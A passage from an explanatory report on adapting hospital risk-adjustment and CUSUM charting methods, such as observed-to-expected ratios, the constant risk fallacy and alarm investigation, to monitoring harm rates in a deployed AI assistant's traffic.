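A claim that no more than 550 in 100,000 adversarial prompts succeed concerns the strength of the safeguards. It remains true if attacks increase but their success rate stays at 500, and becomes false if the rate reaches 600. It can also become false while total harm falls. If the success rate rose to 750 but adversarial prompts fell to 0.1% of traffic, the crude rate would drop to 3.61 and the claim about total harm would still be true.

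A claim about total harm therefore needs an explicit assumption about traffic. If the other baseline rates and the share of personal advice stay the same, the crude rate reaches 5 when adversarial prompts make up about 0.43% of requests. The company could set that share as a limit in the safety case, so that it reviews its argument before the crude rate exceeds 5.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) calls for safety cases that consider risks throughout a system's life. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) discusses dynamic safety cases, which developers keep updating with data from real use. It lists several obstacles to these, including the volume of live data, the difficulty of revising an argument automatically when the AI's behaviour changes, and the lack of agreed standards for trustworthy data. For claims about attacks, those standards would need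 to define what counts as an attempted attack, since a company could otherwise lower its adjusted rate by relabelling ordinary requests as attacks.

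## When the same risk factor means different risks

An analyst who applies one risk model to several deployments (the products, customers or regions through which a company offers its AI model) assumes that each risk factor carries the same risk in all of them. If questions about computer security were ten times as risky as other requests in the baseline period, the risk model treats them as ten times as risky in every deployment. In 2007 the health services researcher Jon Nicholl coined the term *constant risk fallacy* for making this assumption when it is false. An adjustment that rests on this fallacy can be worse than no adjustment, although people usually suppose that even a rough one is fairer than none.

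### A deployment that looks too safe

Suppose a company offers an assistant to the public and also sells it, with the same safeguards, to firms that defend computer networks. Some members of the public who ask about security want help breaking into systems. The firms' staff mostly want to read logs and fix vulnerabilities, so their security prompts lead to harm much less often.

| Invented numbers, rates per 100,000 | Baseline share | Baseline rate | Defenders' share | Defenders' true rate | Rate the risk model expects |
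|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security prompts | 10% | 100 | 80% | 20 | 100 |
| Other requests | 90% | 10 | 20% | 10 | 10 |
| All requests | | **19** | | **18** | **82** |

The crude rates, 19 and 18, are almost equal. But the O/E ratio of 18/82, or 0.22, makes the same assistant look more than four times as safe in the defenders' deployment. The low ratio could also hide a real deterioration. If every harm rate in this deployment tripled, the ratio would still be only 0.66. The rates would have to rise about 4.6-fold before it reached 1.

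To see exactly when adjustment makes a comparison worse, let $T$ be the ratio that a perfectly fair comparison would give. Let $M^*$ be the factor by which the different requests really change the crude rate, and $M$ the factor by which the risk model predicts they will change it. The crude ratio is $T \times M^*$, and adjustment divides it by $M$:

$$\frac{O}{E} = T \times \frac{M^*}{M}$$

So the crude ratio is wrong by a factor of $M^*$ and the O/E ratio by a factor of $M^*/M$. Adjustment reduces the error only if $M$ lies between 1 and $(M^*)^2$. If harder requests double the crude rate, a risk model that predicts a tripling still helps, because it reduces the error from a factor of 2 to a factor of 1.5. A model that predicts a fivefold rise raises it to 2.5. A prediction in the wrong direction always increases the error. That happens here, because the defenders' requests lower the crude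 rate by 5% while the risk model predicts that they will multiply it by 4.3.

The damage depends on the mix of requests as well as the risks. If security prompts made up 10% of the defenders' requests, as in the baseline period, $M$ would be 1 and adjustment would change nothing.

### Different records or different risks

Mohammed, Deeks and colleagues (2009) explain in *Evidence of methodological bias in hospital standardised mortality ratios* how poor records can cause the fallacy. In their invented example, two hospitals each admit 1,000 patients at each of seven levels of comorbidity, meaning illnesses besides the main one. The hospitals give equally good care, and each has 1,500 deaths. Hospital A records every illness, but hospital B misses many, so its patients look healthier than they are. The risk model predicts 1,500 deaths at A but only 743 at B, which makes B look twice as deadly.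 If all hospitals missed illnesses to the same extent, the adjustment would merely be too weak.

Two deployments with identical traffic would also have different O/E ratios if one used a topic labeller that missed half of the security prompts. With the baseline mix, that deployment's expected rate would be 14.5 per 100,000 instead of 19, and its O/E ratio would be 1.31.

Even a perfectly recorded risk factor can mislead if it stands in for something else. Emergency patients are usually very ill, but some hospitals also admit people with minor problems as emergencies, while others treat them and send them home. A national risk model predicts too many deaths at the hospitals that admit them, so those hospitals look safer than they are. The defenders' deployment has the same kind of problem because "security prompt" stands in for an intention to attack someone.

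Mohammed and colleagues suggest identifying factors that may have either problem by asking whether the recorded value would change if the same patient went to a different hospital. Age and sex would stay the same, but the comorbidity score and emergency status might change.

The same risk factor can also carry different risks at different hospitals because their care differs. If a hospital treats emergencies badly, emergency patients there face a higher risk, which should raise the hospital's O/E ratio.

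### Four English hospitals

Mohammed and colleagues looked for the fallacy in England's best-known hospital death ratio. The Dr Foster Unit at Imperial College London developed this ratio, which is O/E multiplied by 100, and the national press published it every year. The researchers studied about 286,000 admissions to four West Midlands hospitals between April 2005 and October 2007. In the first year, the hospitals' ratios ranged from 88 at University Hospital North Staffordshire to 143 at George Eliot Hospital.

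For each factor, they tested for an *interaction* with the hospital, meaning that the factor affected the risk of death differently at that hospital than in the national risk model.

| Factor | Change in the odds of death beyond the national model's allowance |
|---|---|
| Sex, deprivation | No significant difference |
| Age | 1% higher per ten years, in one period |
| Earlier emergency admissions | 6% to 10% higher for each one at three hospitals, in one period |
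| Comorbidity index | From 8% lower to 7% higher per point, in two of three periods |
| Emergency admission | 38% to 355% higher, at every hospital in every period |

The main diagnosis also had significant interactions in every period. The comorbidity effects are small for each point on the index, but across its range of 0 to 6 they add up to odds of death between 39% lower and 50% higher than the national model allowed for.

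North Staffordshire, which had the lowest ratio, recorded the most diagnoses per patient and had the highest comorbidity scores, but its crude death rate, lengths of stay and share of emergencies did not suggest sicker patients. As all four hospitals recorded more diagnoses over time, the interaction shrank and stopped being significant. Significance was harder to reach in the last period, which had only half as many admissions as the one before, but the shrinking effect still suggests that record-keeping was the cause.

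Their explanation for emergency admission is weaker. The share of emergency patients who stayed less than a day ranged from 10.4% to 20.4%, which shows that admission policies differed. Of the patients who stayed less than a day, 46 in 1,000 died, compared with 107 in 1,000 of those who stayed longer. At those rates, however, reducing the share of short stays from 20.4% to 10.4% raises the average risk of death for emergency patients by only about 6%, far less than the interactions in the table.

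Bad care may explain part of the rest. The 355% figure came from Mid Staffordshire in 2006–07. *Strengths and weaknesses of hospital standardised mortality ratios* (Bottle, Jarman and Aylin, 2011) reports that the regulator's 2008 investigation of that hospital focused on emergency admissions and found poor care that had caused unnecessary deaths. A ratio that adjusted for the extra danger of being an emergency patient there would have hidden the poor care it was meant to detect.

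### The reply from the ratio's makers

The Dr Foster Unit accepted that poor recording affects the ratios but disputed the size of the effect. *Monitoring mortality* (Aylin, Bottle and Jarman, 2009) called the example of the two hospitals extreme and artificial. It recalculated the 2007–08 ratios without comorbidity and found a change of more than five points at only 16% of hospital trusts, the bodies that run English hospitals. In a response posted alongside *Strengths and weaknesses of hospital standardised mortality ratios*, the makers of the ratios wrote that the effect of coding in any one year was "more modest than critics suspect". They argued that it hardly matters for a screening tool whether a hospital scores 118 or 122.

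Their full analysis included several other changes. The original and altered ratios were highly correlated (above 0.8), but differences of up to ten points were common, and a significant minority of hospitals could cross the limits that mark unusual results. Leaving out emergency patients who went home alive the same day had the least effect, which also counts against the admission-policy explanation.

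A less reassuring graph from the makers' own response shows that hospitals that recorded about 2.5 diagnoses per patient had ratios 15 to 20 points higher than those that recorded nearly six, according to Straight Statistics' *The coding maze*. But the data points were widely scattered, and hospitals that keep better records may also give better care.

Mohammed and colleagues showed that the risks were not constant, but they did not show how far this distorted the ratios, and four hospitals cannot represent England. The makers of the ratios showed that adjusting for comorbidity rarely changes a hospital's broad position. That is a good answer when the ratios are used to pick out hospitals to investigate, but not when a hospital is close to the limit or when hospitals are ranked in a league table, where a few points can change the order.

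Comparing results with and without a factor can also fail to reveal bias. Suppose a hospital's patients are sicker than average, but it records so few of their illnesses that they look average. Its ratio will be the same whether or not the analyst adjusts for comorbidity, and too high both times.

Research on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suggests that errors in choosing which cases to count can distort adjusted death rates more than errors in the risk factors. *Understanding the biases to sepsis surveillance and quality assurance* compared billing codes with reviews of patients' charts. When reviewers identified the sepsis patients and only the risk factors came from codes, hospitals' adjusted death rates correlated at 0.91 with rates based entirely on charts. When the codes also determined who had sepsis, the correlation fell to 0.09. A company that monitors only its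 mental health conversations should therefore first check whether it has found them all.

### Testing for an interaction

Mohammed and colleagues' test translates directly to AI traffic. If $\hat p$ is the risk model's probability of harm for a request and $x$ is 1 when the request has the factor and 0 when it does not, the analyst fits

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \ln\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p} + a_g + d_g\,x$$

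The term $a_g$ measures how much safer or more dangerous deployment $g$ is overall, and $d_g$ measures how much the factor's effect differs there. If $d_g$ is zero, the factor has the same effect on the odds as in the baseline period. In the defenders' deployment, $e^{d_g}$ is 0.2 because security prompts are twice as risky as other requests, compared with ten times as risky in the baseline period.

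Even an interaction that large is easy to miss when harms are rare. In 100,000 requests, the defenders' deployment would have about 18 harm events, two of them from requests that are not about security. Those two are 11% of the harm events, instead of the 2.4% expected if the baseline risks applied. An exact test at the 5% level would detect the difference only about a third of the time. With a million requests and 180 harm events, the test would almost always detect it. A small deployment that passes the test may therefore still have the problem.

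In very large samples, by contrast, even trivial differences become statistically significant, as the 1% effect of age did in the hospital study. Running many tests also creates false alarms, as it does when an analyst tests every stratum separately. Analysts can reduce both problems by looking at the size of each effect and pulling the estimates from small deployments towards the average.

Mohammed and colleagues warn that no statistical method can show whether an interaction comes from differences in records, patients or care, so someone has to investigate. AI companies have an advantage because they can replay requests. The company in the example could run the defenders' security prompts through the general public's deployment. If the harm rate stays near 20 per 100,000, the defenders' prompts are milder. If it rises to 100, the defenders' deployment has better safeguards and its ratio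 of 0.22 is fair. To check the records, one labeller can relabel a sample of requests from both deployments without knowing which deployment each came from.

### What to do about an unstable factor

The most direct remedy is to give the deployment its own risk model, or at least its own coefficient for the unstable factor. The defenders' own baseline rates give an expected rate of 18 and an O/E ratio of 1.00, and a tripling of harm would raise the ratio to 3.00. Bottle and colleagues note that coding differences between hospitals are less of a problem when a hospital compares itself with its own past results. But a hospital can also change how it records illness. Mid Staffordshire's average comorbidity score rose from 2.8 to 4.7 in two years, at least partly because of coding, and this raised its expected deaths.

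A separate model for the defenders would also need 2.2 million of their requests to collect 400 harm events, the number that gives a 5% standard error. More seriously, a deployment that has always been dangerous will get a ratio of 1, because it is compared with its own record. Separate models are therefore useful for detecting changes within a deployment, but not for ranking deployments.

The analyst could instead drop the factor. Without it, the defenders' ratio is 18/19, or 0.95, which is almost right, but only by luck. If their security prompts were as risky as everyone else's, the crude rate would be 82, and an unchanged assistant would look 4.3 times as harmful as before.

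England's health department kept both disputed factors, comorbidity and type of admission, in the official death index it introduced in 2011. Campbell, Jacques and colleagues (2012), in *Developing a summary hospital mortality index*, found that adding them to age and sex raised the average C statistic from 0.763 to 0.830 and changed the index by at least 5% at about 35 hospitals. They fitted a separate model for each of 138 diagnosis groups and did not include the hospital as a variable in any of them, so they could not test whether the factors carried the same risk at every hospital. They feared that including it might remove some of the differences due to poor care.

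Better measurement can sometimes keep a risk factor usable. *Index Blood Tests and National Early Warning Scores within 24 Hours* describes two identical unconscious stroke patients, one labelled "stroke" and the other "syncope", or fainting. Their blood tests would be the same, so the researchers adjust for the test results. An AI company can similarly run the same version of one labeller on the messages from every deployment. This fixes differences in how the factor is recorded, but it would not help with the defenders, whose prompts really are about security.

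Whichever model the company chooses, it should publish the ratio with and without any doubtful factor. If the two ratios were 0.22 and 0.95, readers would see that the verdict depends almost entirely on how risky the defenders' security prompts are. Plotting observed and expected harm separately also helps. Mohammed and Stevens (2013) did this in *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio* for a hospital trust whose ratio had jumped from 99 to 118. A ratio can rise because expected deaths fell, and that fall may come from a change in the records.

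### Language, topic and account type

The language of a message, like a patient's age, doesn't depend on where it is recorded, but it can be a proxy for different things in different products. A Spanish message to a general chatbot could be about anything, while one to a bank's customer service assistant is probably about an account. Some apparent differences in risk between languages may also arise because harm classifiers are less accurate in some languages.

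Topic labels resemble comorbidity scores because they depend on the labeller, its instructions and the amount of text it sees. *Observational intensity bias associated with illness adjustment* (Wennberg, Staiger and colleagues, 2013) studied this kind of bias in a sample of 5.2 million Medicare patients across 306 regions. People who see doctors more often have more chances to be diagnosed, so they can look sicker than equally ill people elsewhere. Likewise, a product with long conversations gives a labeller more chances to find a sensitive topic.

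Account type is probably the least safe of these factors to adjust for. Like emergency admission, it depends on the provider's own practices. A "business account" may belong to a bank with its own filters in one region and to a student who wanted a higher usage limit in another.

AI companies do not appear to have published harm rates from real traffic for the same label in different products, so the evidence is indirect. In the audit of mental health chatbots described earlier, the risk of a given intent depended on the user's psychological vulnerability, so a label for that intent could carry more risk in a product that attracts more vulnerable people. Mishra and colleagues' tests show that identical prompts can carry different risks with different AI models, but that difference comes from the models, so an O/E ratio should reflect it.

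In Anthropic's study of accounts banned for malicious cyber activity, however, the attackers' risk level was not correlated with how they accessed Claude. The study covered only people the company had already caught, so a security question from an ordinary developer may still be safer than the same question from an ordinary chat user.

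## The risk-adjusted CUSUM chart

A company that calculates an O/E ratio every week still has to decide when the ratio is high enough to act on. If it judges each week separately, it may miss a small but lasting deterioration, because several slightly bad weeks in a row can be strong evidence even when no single week is. If it waits to pool a year of data, users may suffer months of extra harm. A *CUSUM chart* (short for cumulative sum) keeps a running total of the evidence and raises an alarm when the total gets high enough. Page introduced the method for factories in 1954, and Steiner and colleagues adapted it in 2000 for surgical patients with different risks.

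### How the running total works

The chart compares two explanations of the outcomes. One is that performance has not changed, so request $t$ leads to harm with the risk model's probability $p_t$. The other is that performance has got worse and the odds of harm are now $R$ times as high, which makes the probability of harm $Rp_t/(1-p_t+Rp_t)$. The analyst chooses $R$ in advance.

Once the outcome is known, the analyst divides its probability under the second explanation by its probability under the first. The result is $R/(1-p_t+Rp_t)$ for a harm event and $1/(1-p_t+Rp_t)$ for a harmless reply. Taking logarithms allows the analyst to add the evidence from different requests instead of multiplying it. With $y_t$ equal to 1 for a harm event and 0 otherwise, the score for each request is

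$$W_t = y_t \ln R - \ln(1 - p_t + R p_t)$$

When $R$ is above 1, harm events have positive scores and harmless replies have negative ones. The running total starts at $X_0 = 0$ and follows the rule

$$X_t = \max(0,\; X_{t-1} + W_t)$$

The total is never allowed to fall below zero, because a long run of good results could otherwise push it so low that a later deterioration would take months to bring it back up. The last time the total was zero is a useful estimate of when the deterioration began.

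The chart raises an alarm when $X_t$ reaches the *control limit*, $h$. If $R$ is 2 and $h$ is 4.5, the outcomes since the last zero are then at least 90 times as likely under doubled odds as under unchanged performance. Because the chart restarts whenever it returns to zero, chance alone will eventually produce a run that bad. Analysts therefore set the limit by its *average run length* (ARL), the mean number of requests or patients until an alarm. Raising the limit makes false alarms rarer but real deteriorations slower to detect. If every case has the same risk, no other chart with the same ARL under unchanged performance has a shorter ARL than this chart once the odds have risen $R$-fold. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, say the scores are probably close to optimal when risks differ.

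A chart with a long ARL can still give a false alarm early. Gombay, Hussein and Steiner (2011) point out in *Monitoring binary outcomes using risk-adjusted charts* that more than half of false alarms come before the ARL, because a few very long runs pull up the average. With an ARL of nine years, the chance of a false alarm in the first year is about 10%.

### Two misleading surgical records

Steiner and colleagues tested the chart on 6,994 heart operations at one British centre between 1992 and 1998. In 461 of them (6.6%), the patient died within 30 days. The researchers used the first two years as a baseline and monitored the other five. One chart was designed to detect a doubling of the odds of death, and a second to detect a halving. Each had an ARL of about 9,600 operations, or roughly nine years.

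The scores depend on the patient's risk before the operation. For a patient with a Parsonnet score of zero, whose risk of death is 2.5%, a death adds 0.67 to the total and survival subtracts 0.024. For a patient with a score of 50, whose risk is about 54%, a death adds only 0.26 and survival subtracts 0.43. (These scores use the corrected coefficient of 0.077, which Gombay and colleagues also give.)

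The trainee surgeons operated mostly on low-risk patients, and only 2.5% of their patients died. An unadjusted chart signalled an improvement around March 1995, but the risk-adjusted chart showed that they were doing about as well as expected. A hospital that relied on the unadjusted chart might have told other surgeons to copy the trainees' methods. For one experienced surgeon, the unadjusted chart signalled a deterioration just before the end of 1994, but this alarm disappeared after adjusting for the surgeon's riskier patients.

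Steiner and colleagues refitted the risk model to 1,000 random resamples of the baseline data to check how much these results depended on it. The conclusion about the trainees was robust, but the one about the experienced surgeon was less certain because the 95th percentile of the resulting totals briefly crossed the control limit in mid-1995.

Risk adjustment could not correct for how the hospital attributed cases to surgeons. When a trainee's operation ran into serious difficulty, a consultant took over and the hospital counted the case as the consultant's. An AI product that passes difficult conversations to a second model could have the same problem, because the second model's chart would include harm that began with the first.

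Steiner and colleagues also tried simpler scores, adding $1-p_t$ for a death and subtracting $p_t$ for a survival. When both charts had the same ARL under unchanged performance, the one with simpler scores took an average of 485 operations to detect a doubling of the odds of death, compared with 215 for the one with log-likelihood scores. The simpler scores average zero when performance is unchanged, so the total can easily rise by chance and the chart needs a higher control limit. The log-likelihood scores average slightly less than zero, so the total tends to fall back after a chance rise.

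### Scores for rare harm

Harm is so rare in chatbot traffic that the formula becomes simpler. When $(R-1)p_t$ is small, $\ln(1-p_t+Rp_t)$ is almost equal to $(R-1)p_t$, so

$$W_t \approx y_t \ln R - (R-1)\,p_t$$

Every harm event now has almost the same score. With $R=2$, the score is 0.693 for an ordinary request in the invented example and 0.688 for an adversarial prompt. The risk adjustment comes almost entirely from the amount subtracted for each harmless reply, which is 0.00002 for an ordinary request and 0.005 for an adversarial prompt. Canceling one harm event therefore takes about 35,000 harmless replies to ordinary requests, but only about 140 to adversarial prompts.

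Adding up a week of these scores gives

$$O \ln R - (R-1)E$$

The company can therefore update the chart from the week's observed and expected totals. Drug-safety researchers use the same expression to compare observed and expected side effects, as *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (2015) explains.

In the running example, 700 harm events occurred in a week when the risk model predicted 620. The expected count on an unadjusted chart would be only 386, the baseline rate multiplied by 10 million requests.

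| $R$ | Break-even O/E ratio | Week's score, adjusted (E = 620) | Week's score, unadjusted (E = 386) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.44 | −135 | +99 |
| 1.5 | 1.23 | −26 | +91 |
| 1.25 | 1.12 | +1.2 | +60 |
| 1.1 | 1.05 | +4.7 | +28 |

With $R = 1.25$, the adjusted total rises by 1.2 and the unadjusted total rises by 60. Most of the unadjusted rise comes from the harder mix. If the system had not changed and had caused exactly 620 harm events, the unadjusted score would still have been +42, and the adjusted score −17.

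With $R=2$, the adjusted score is −135, so a chart that starts the week at zero and updates at the end of it stays there, despite 80 extra harm events. The weekly score is zero when

$$\frac{O}{E} = \frac{R-1}{\ln R}$$

This break-even ratio is a little less than halfway between 1 and $R$. The total tends to climb when the actual ratio is above it and otherwise can reach the control limit only by chance, because it tends to fall. A chart designed to detect a doubling may therefore miss a rise of 20% or 30% for a long time, even if the rise involves many harm events.

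A Danish study shows how a flat chart can mislead. *Use of risk-adjusted CUSUM charts to monitor 30-day mortality in Danish hospitals* (2018) monitored 24 hospital units with $R = 1.5$. The researchers set the limits to give one false alarm per unit every 25 years, or about one a year across all 24. There were eight alarms in 2015, so most were probably not chance. Before one alarm in February, the chart had been stable even though, by the study's own figures, 8.11% of patients died in those weeks, compared with an expected 6.74%. The chart stayed flat because this ratio, 1.20, is close to the break-even point. The researchers, however, took the stable chart to mean that mortality was similar to the year before.

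### Choosing R when there are many harm events

Hospitals often choose an $R$ of 1.5 or 2 because they have too few deaths to detect smaller changes quickly. Even with $R=1.5$, the typical Danish unit would take 50 days on average to detect a 50% rise in the odds of death. The invented assistant has 620 expected harm events a week, so its chart can use a much smaller $R$.

Suppose the company updates its chart continuously and accepts one false alarm every five years on average. With $R=1.25$, the control limit would be about 8.3, and the chart would take an average of about 12 days to detect the 13% rise in the example and three days to detect a 25% rise. With $R=1.1$, the limit would be about 6.6, and the chart would take about nine days to detect the 13% rise and four to detect the 25% rise. These estimates assume that harm events are independent and that the risk model is exact. With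 $R=1.1$, a risk model that underpredicts harm by only 5% would bring an unchanged system to the break-even point.

The best $R$ is close to the true size of the change, which nobody knows beforehand. *Poisson-FOCuS* (2022), a paper on detecting bursts of gamma rays, notes that covering all sizes with charts of this kind requires a grid of values. A company could run charts with $R$ set to 1.1, 1.25 and 2, using the last mainly to catch a sudden failure within hours. Gomon, Fiocco and colleagues (2023), in *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R*, describe a chart for survival times that instead estimates the size of the change from the data. This chart can be unstable at first, when there are few events.

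More charts also mean more false alarms. A company that runs a separate chart for each of 20 harms in each of 50 languages has 1,000 charts. If each chart gives one false alarm every five years, the company would have to investigate about 200 a year. *National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) describes a much stricter limit in England's national system of hospital death alerts, where each chart has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in a year. The system covers 122 diagnoses and procedures at about 150 hospital trusts, so chance should produce at most about 19 alerts a year, but about 90 occur.

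### Making the chart easier to read

The running total has no everyday unit, so a manager can't tell how many people a value of 6 represents. Many hospitals prefer a *variable life-adjusted display* (VLAD), which plots cumulative expected deaths minus observed deaths. If the line falls by 80, there have been 80 more deaths than expected.

The VLAD has no reset at zero, so good results build up credit. Suppose the invented assistant causes 5% less harm than expected for ten weeks and earns a credit of 310 harm events. If harm then rises to 80 events a week above expectation, the line will take almost four weeks to return to zero. Anyone watching for a change of slope could notice the rise sooner, but an alarm based on the line's height would come late.

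Steiner and Woodall simulated 10,000 CUSUM charts in each of four situations and compared them with published VLAD simulations of the same situations. They used $R=2$ and an ARL of about 1,300 patients when performance was unchanged.

| Simulated deaths | Patient at which they checked | VLADs beyond limit | CUSUM charts beyond limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, as expected | 200th | 3% | 3% |
| 2% instead of 1%, from the start | 50th | 8% | 5% |
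| The same | 200th | 21% | 32% |
| 10%, as expected, but with six deaths in a row from the 94th patient | 100th | 32% | 100% |
| 10%, as expected, then 12.5% after the 100th patient | 200th | 7% | 12% |

The CUSUM chart did better in most comparisons, but neither method was good at detecting small changes among 200 patients. The simulations gave every patient the same risk, so they did not test how well either method works when the mix of patients changes. Steiner and Woodall suggest showing surgeons the VLAD while using a CUSUM chart in the background to determine when to raise the alarm.

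*Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* (Cordier, Prieur and colleagues, 2024) combines an observed-minus-expected plot and a CUSUM chart in one graph. The line shows observed minus expected events, so it rises when results are worse than expected. The CUSUM chart runs hidden in the background. When it raises an alarm, the software colours the line red from the CUSUM's last zero to the alarm. It marks improvements in green, and gives the number of extra or avoided events in each coloured stretch.

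Cordier and colleagues tried this with data on 45 surgeons in Lyon. One digestive surgeon had 2.5 fewer major complications than expected over 145 operations, which looks unremarkable, but the chart marked two bad stretches, with two and three extra complications, and three good ones. Two of the good stretches began around the surgeon's return from holidays. The timing might be a clue about fatigue, or a coincidence found by looking for explanations afterwards.

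The event counts will tend to exaggerate the underlying change, because the software chooses each stretch for its unusually bad or good results. The display would still be easier for an AI company to understand than a score alone, particularly if it also showed the hidden total approaching its limit.

### CUSUM charts for AI

No AI developer appears to have published a risk-adjusted CUSUM chart of harm across its traffic. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) comes closest to proposing one. Xie argues that companies should monitor deployed models much as factories monitor production, with alarms for lasting changes in behaviour such as refusals or unsafe replies. Xie recognises that prompts and users change over time, but provides no data and no formula for adjusting the scores for those changes.

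Researchers have used CUSUM methods within single conversations. *SafeDream* (2026) adds up risk scores turn by turn to detect an attack spread over several messages. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) checks a reply token by token to find where made-up claims begin. These systems could stop a conversation from going wrong, but they are not designed to detect a rise in harm across millions of conversations. In medicine, *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) uses a CUSUM chart to check whether algorithms that predict patients' risks are still accurate.

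Other researchers monitor AI systems with different statistics. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) lists methods that use confidence sequences and e-processes, which can limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. A CUSUM chart can't do this because it always raises one eventually. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a small number of human labels with labels from an AI model. In a question-answering test, its false-alarm rate stayed below the 15% target throughout. But this method is designed to detect any change in the data that makes errors more common, so a harder mix of requests could trigger it even if the system handles each kind of request as well as before.

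### What to check after an alarm

An alarm means only that there was more harm than the risk model predicted. Queensland Health's *Variable life adjusted display and other national patient safety indicators guideline* (2024) tells Australian hospitals not to immediately treat an alarm as a sign of bad performance. It recommends a *pyramid of investigation*, which starts with the data and the mix of patients, then moves to resources, procedures and finally individual staff.

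*Performance monitoring in Australia and England* (Mohammed and Stevens, 2007) argues that most explanations lie near the base of the pyramid. It gives the example of two family doctors with unusually high death rates, whom investigators identified after the arrest of Harold Shipman, an English doctor who murdered his patients. Their rates were high because they had many patients in nursing homes, which the risk model did not account for. *Identifying variations in quality of care in Queensland hospitals* (Duckett, Coory and Sketcher-Baker, 2007) reports that when Queensland began using the pyramid, the first investigations found many errors in diagnosis codes.

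In England, by contrast, an alert from the national system, which uses log-likelihood CUSUM charts, was critical in triggering the first investigation into Stafford Hospital, according to *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*. Cecil and colleagues looked at 154 alerts from 2011 to 2013 that the regulator had asked trusts to investigate. The trusts found care they could improve in 69% of cases and coding problems in 50%, while an unusual mix of patients was the whole explanation in only 2%. However, a review of two dozen sets of patient notes will probably find something to improve at any trust, and there was no comparison with trusts that had no alert. Trusts thought that failings might have affected patients' outcomes in only 25% of cases.

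The better reason to check the data first is that it takes little time or effort. If the possible harm is severe, a company should tighten its filters while it investigates.

**Data.** The company should first check whether observed harm rose or expected harm fell. At the hospital trust that Mohammed and Stevens studied, the mortality ratio jumped while observed deaths were stable. Expected deaths at one of its two hospitals had been below average for ten months in a row. The recorded illnesses suggested that patients were healthier, yet they were staying longer, so the likely cause was less thorough record-keeping. A broken topic labeller could similarly lower the expected harm for AI traffic. The company should also look for repeated requests. If one person sends a successful prompt fifty times, the total rises by about 11 with $R = 1.25$, enough to cause an alarm by itself.

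**Classifier.** A tiny change in the harm classifier can make the system look more harmful. The 80 extra harm events in the example amount to eight per million requests, so a classifier that wrongly flags eight more harmless replies per million would produce all of them. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends keeping the same version of the labelling model where possible, because providers update their models, and relabelling old content when definitions change. After an alarm, staff can read the 700 flagged replies and run the current classifier on stored replies from the baseline period. A small random sample of old replies would almost certainly miss such a rare error, so this second check should concentrate on replies that score near the classifier's threshold.

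Next, the company should compare observed with expected harm in each stratum since the chart last stood at zero. In the example, all the extra harm comes from adversarial prompts, so the company should rerun stored attacks to see whether attackers have become more skilled. The Danish researchers also broke down the February alarm by diagnosis and found excess deaths among patients with pneumonia, lung disease and hip fractures. Other quality measures later confirmed the problems with lung disease and hip fractures.

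**Model and safeguards.** If the first three checks do not explain the alarm, the company should list every change it made around the time the chart was last at zero, including edits to the system prompt and filter settings. It can then replay recent requests with each change reversed in turn. Steiner and colleagues advise having an independent expert review the deaths and also consider the rest of the surgical team. Similarly, the fault in an AI product may lie in a filter or search tool instead of the model.

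After fixing the problem, the company should reset the chart to zero and see whether it climbs again. The Danish researchers did not reset theirs because the charts reached hospitals about three months late. In England, a typical alert letter went out 15 weeks after the chart crossed its limit, and investigations that included reviewing patients' notes took about a year. An AI company that stores its conversations and labels them automatically could finish the first two checks within a day.

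## False alarms and missed changes from shifting mix and outdated risk models

The chart itself causes some false alarms. A control limit designed to give one false alarm every five years does so only if the company set it for the current mix of requests and measured the baseline harm rates accurately, and if each kind of request is still as risky as it was in the baseline period. For AI traffic, a change in the mix affects the chart's accuracy least, and an outdated risk model probably affects it most.

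### A new mix with a perfect risk model

Even a perfect risk model does not keep the false-alarm rate constant when the mix of patients changes. High-risk patients die more often, so the running total moves further with each operation and reaches the control limit by chance after fewer patients.

Tian and colleagues (2015) applied one fixed limit to five groups of patients drawn from the British heart operations that Steiner and colleagues had studied. When performance was unchanged, the average run length (ARL) varied considerably between the groups and fell as their average risk score rose. In *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, Wittenberg (2022) repeated the test with more than 100,000 artificial mixes. In the worst mix, false alarms were almost twice as frequent as intended. The average risk score affected the false alarm rate much more than the spread of the scores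 did.

| Patients (limit set for an ARL of 7,500) | Average Parsonnet score | Patients until a false alarm, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial low-risk mix | 2.6 | 12,434 |
| Surgeon with the lowest-risk patients | 4.3 | 10,759 |
| All surgeons, 1992–93 | 8.9 | 7,500 |
| Surgeon with the highest-risk patients | 12.5 | 6,063 |
| Artificial high-risk mix | 19.4 | 4,342 |

The extremes are artificial. The mix changed much less at the real hospital, where the yearly mix between 1994 and 1998 moved the ARL by no more than about 10% from its intended value. A calculation error had a larger effect. The original study reported an ARL of about 9,600 operations for its chart for worsening results, but Wittenberg recalculated it more precisely as 7,388.

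Wittenberg also simulated a chart that raised a false alarm roughly 150 patients after the mix became riskier, and another that missed a real doubling of the odds of death after the mix became safer. These are single runs chosen to show what can go wrong. With an ARL of 4,342, the chance of a false alarm within 150 patients is only about 3%.

### Limits that move with the patients

One solution is to let the control limit change as patients arrive. Zhang and Woodall (2015), in *Dynamic probability control limits for risk-adjusted Bernoulli CUSUM charts*, use simulation to set a new limit for each patient. They simulate many charts for the same sequence of patients, drawing each outcome from the risk model as if performance had not changed. After each patient, they set the limit so that a small fixed fraction of the simulated charts, say one in 7,500, exceed it, then discard those charts and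 continue with the rest. The chance of a false alarm at each patient, given none so far, therefore stays the same whatever the mix. The method uses only the risks of patients who have already arrived, so it doesn't require a prediction of the future mix.

The American transplant registry uses a simpler version. *New Quality Monitoring Tools Provided by the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients* (Snyder, Salkowski and colleagues, 2014) explains that a limit designed for ten low-risk transplants a year might not suit a hospital that starts doing 25 high-risk ones. The registry simulates 500 charts for each hospital from its own expected events over the past three years, and sets the limit at the level that only 5% of those charts ever exceed. A hospital performing as expected has about a 5% chance of a false alarm within the three-year window. The window moves forward every month, so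 the chance over a decade is higher.

### Counting in expected harm

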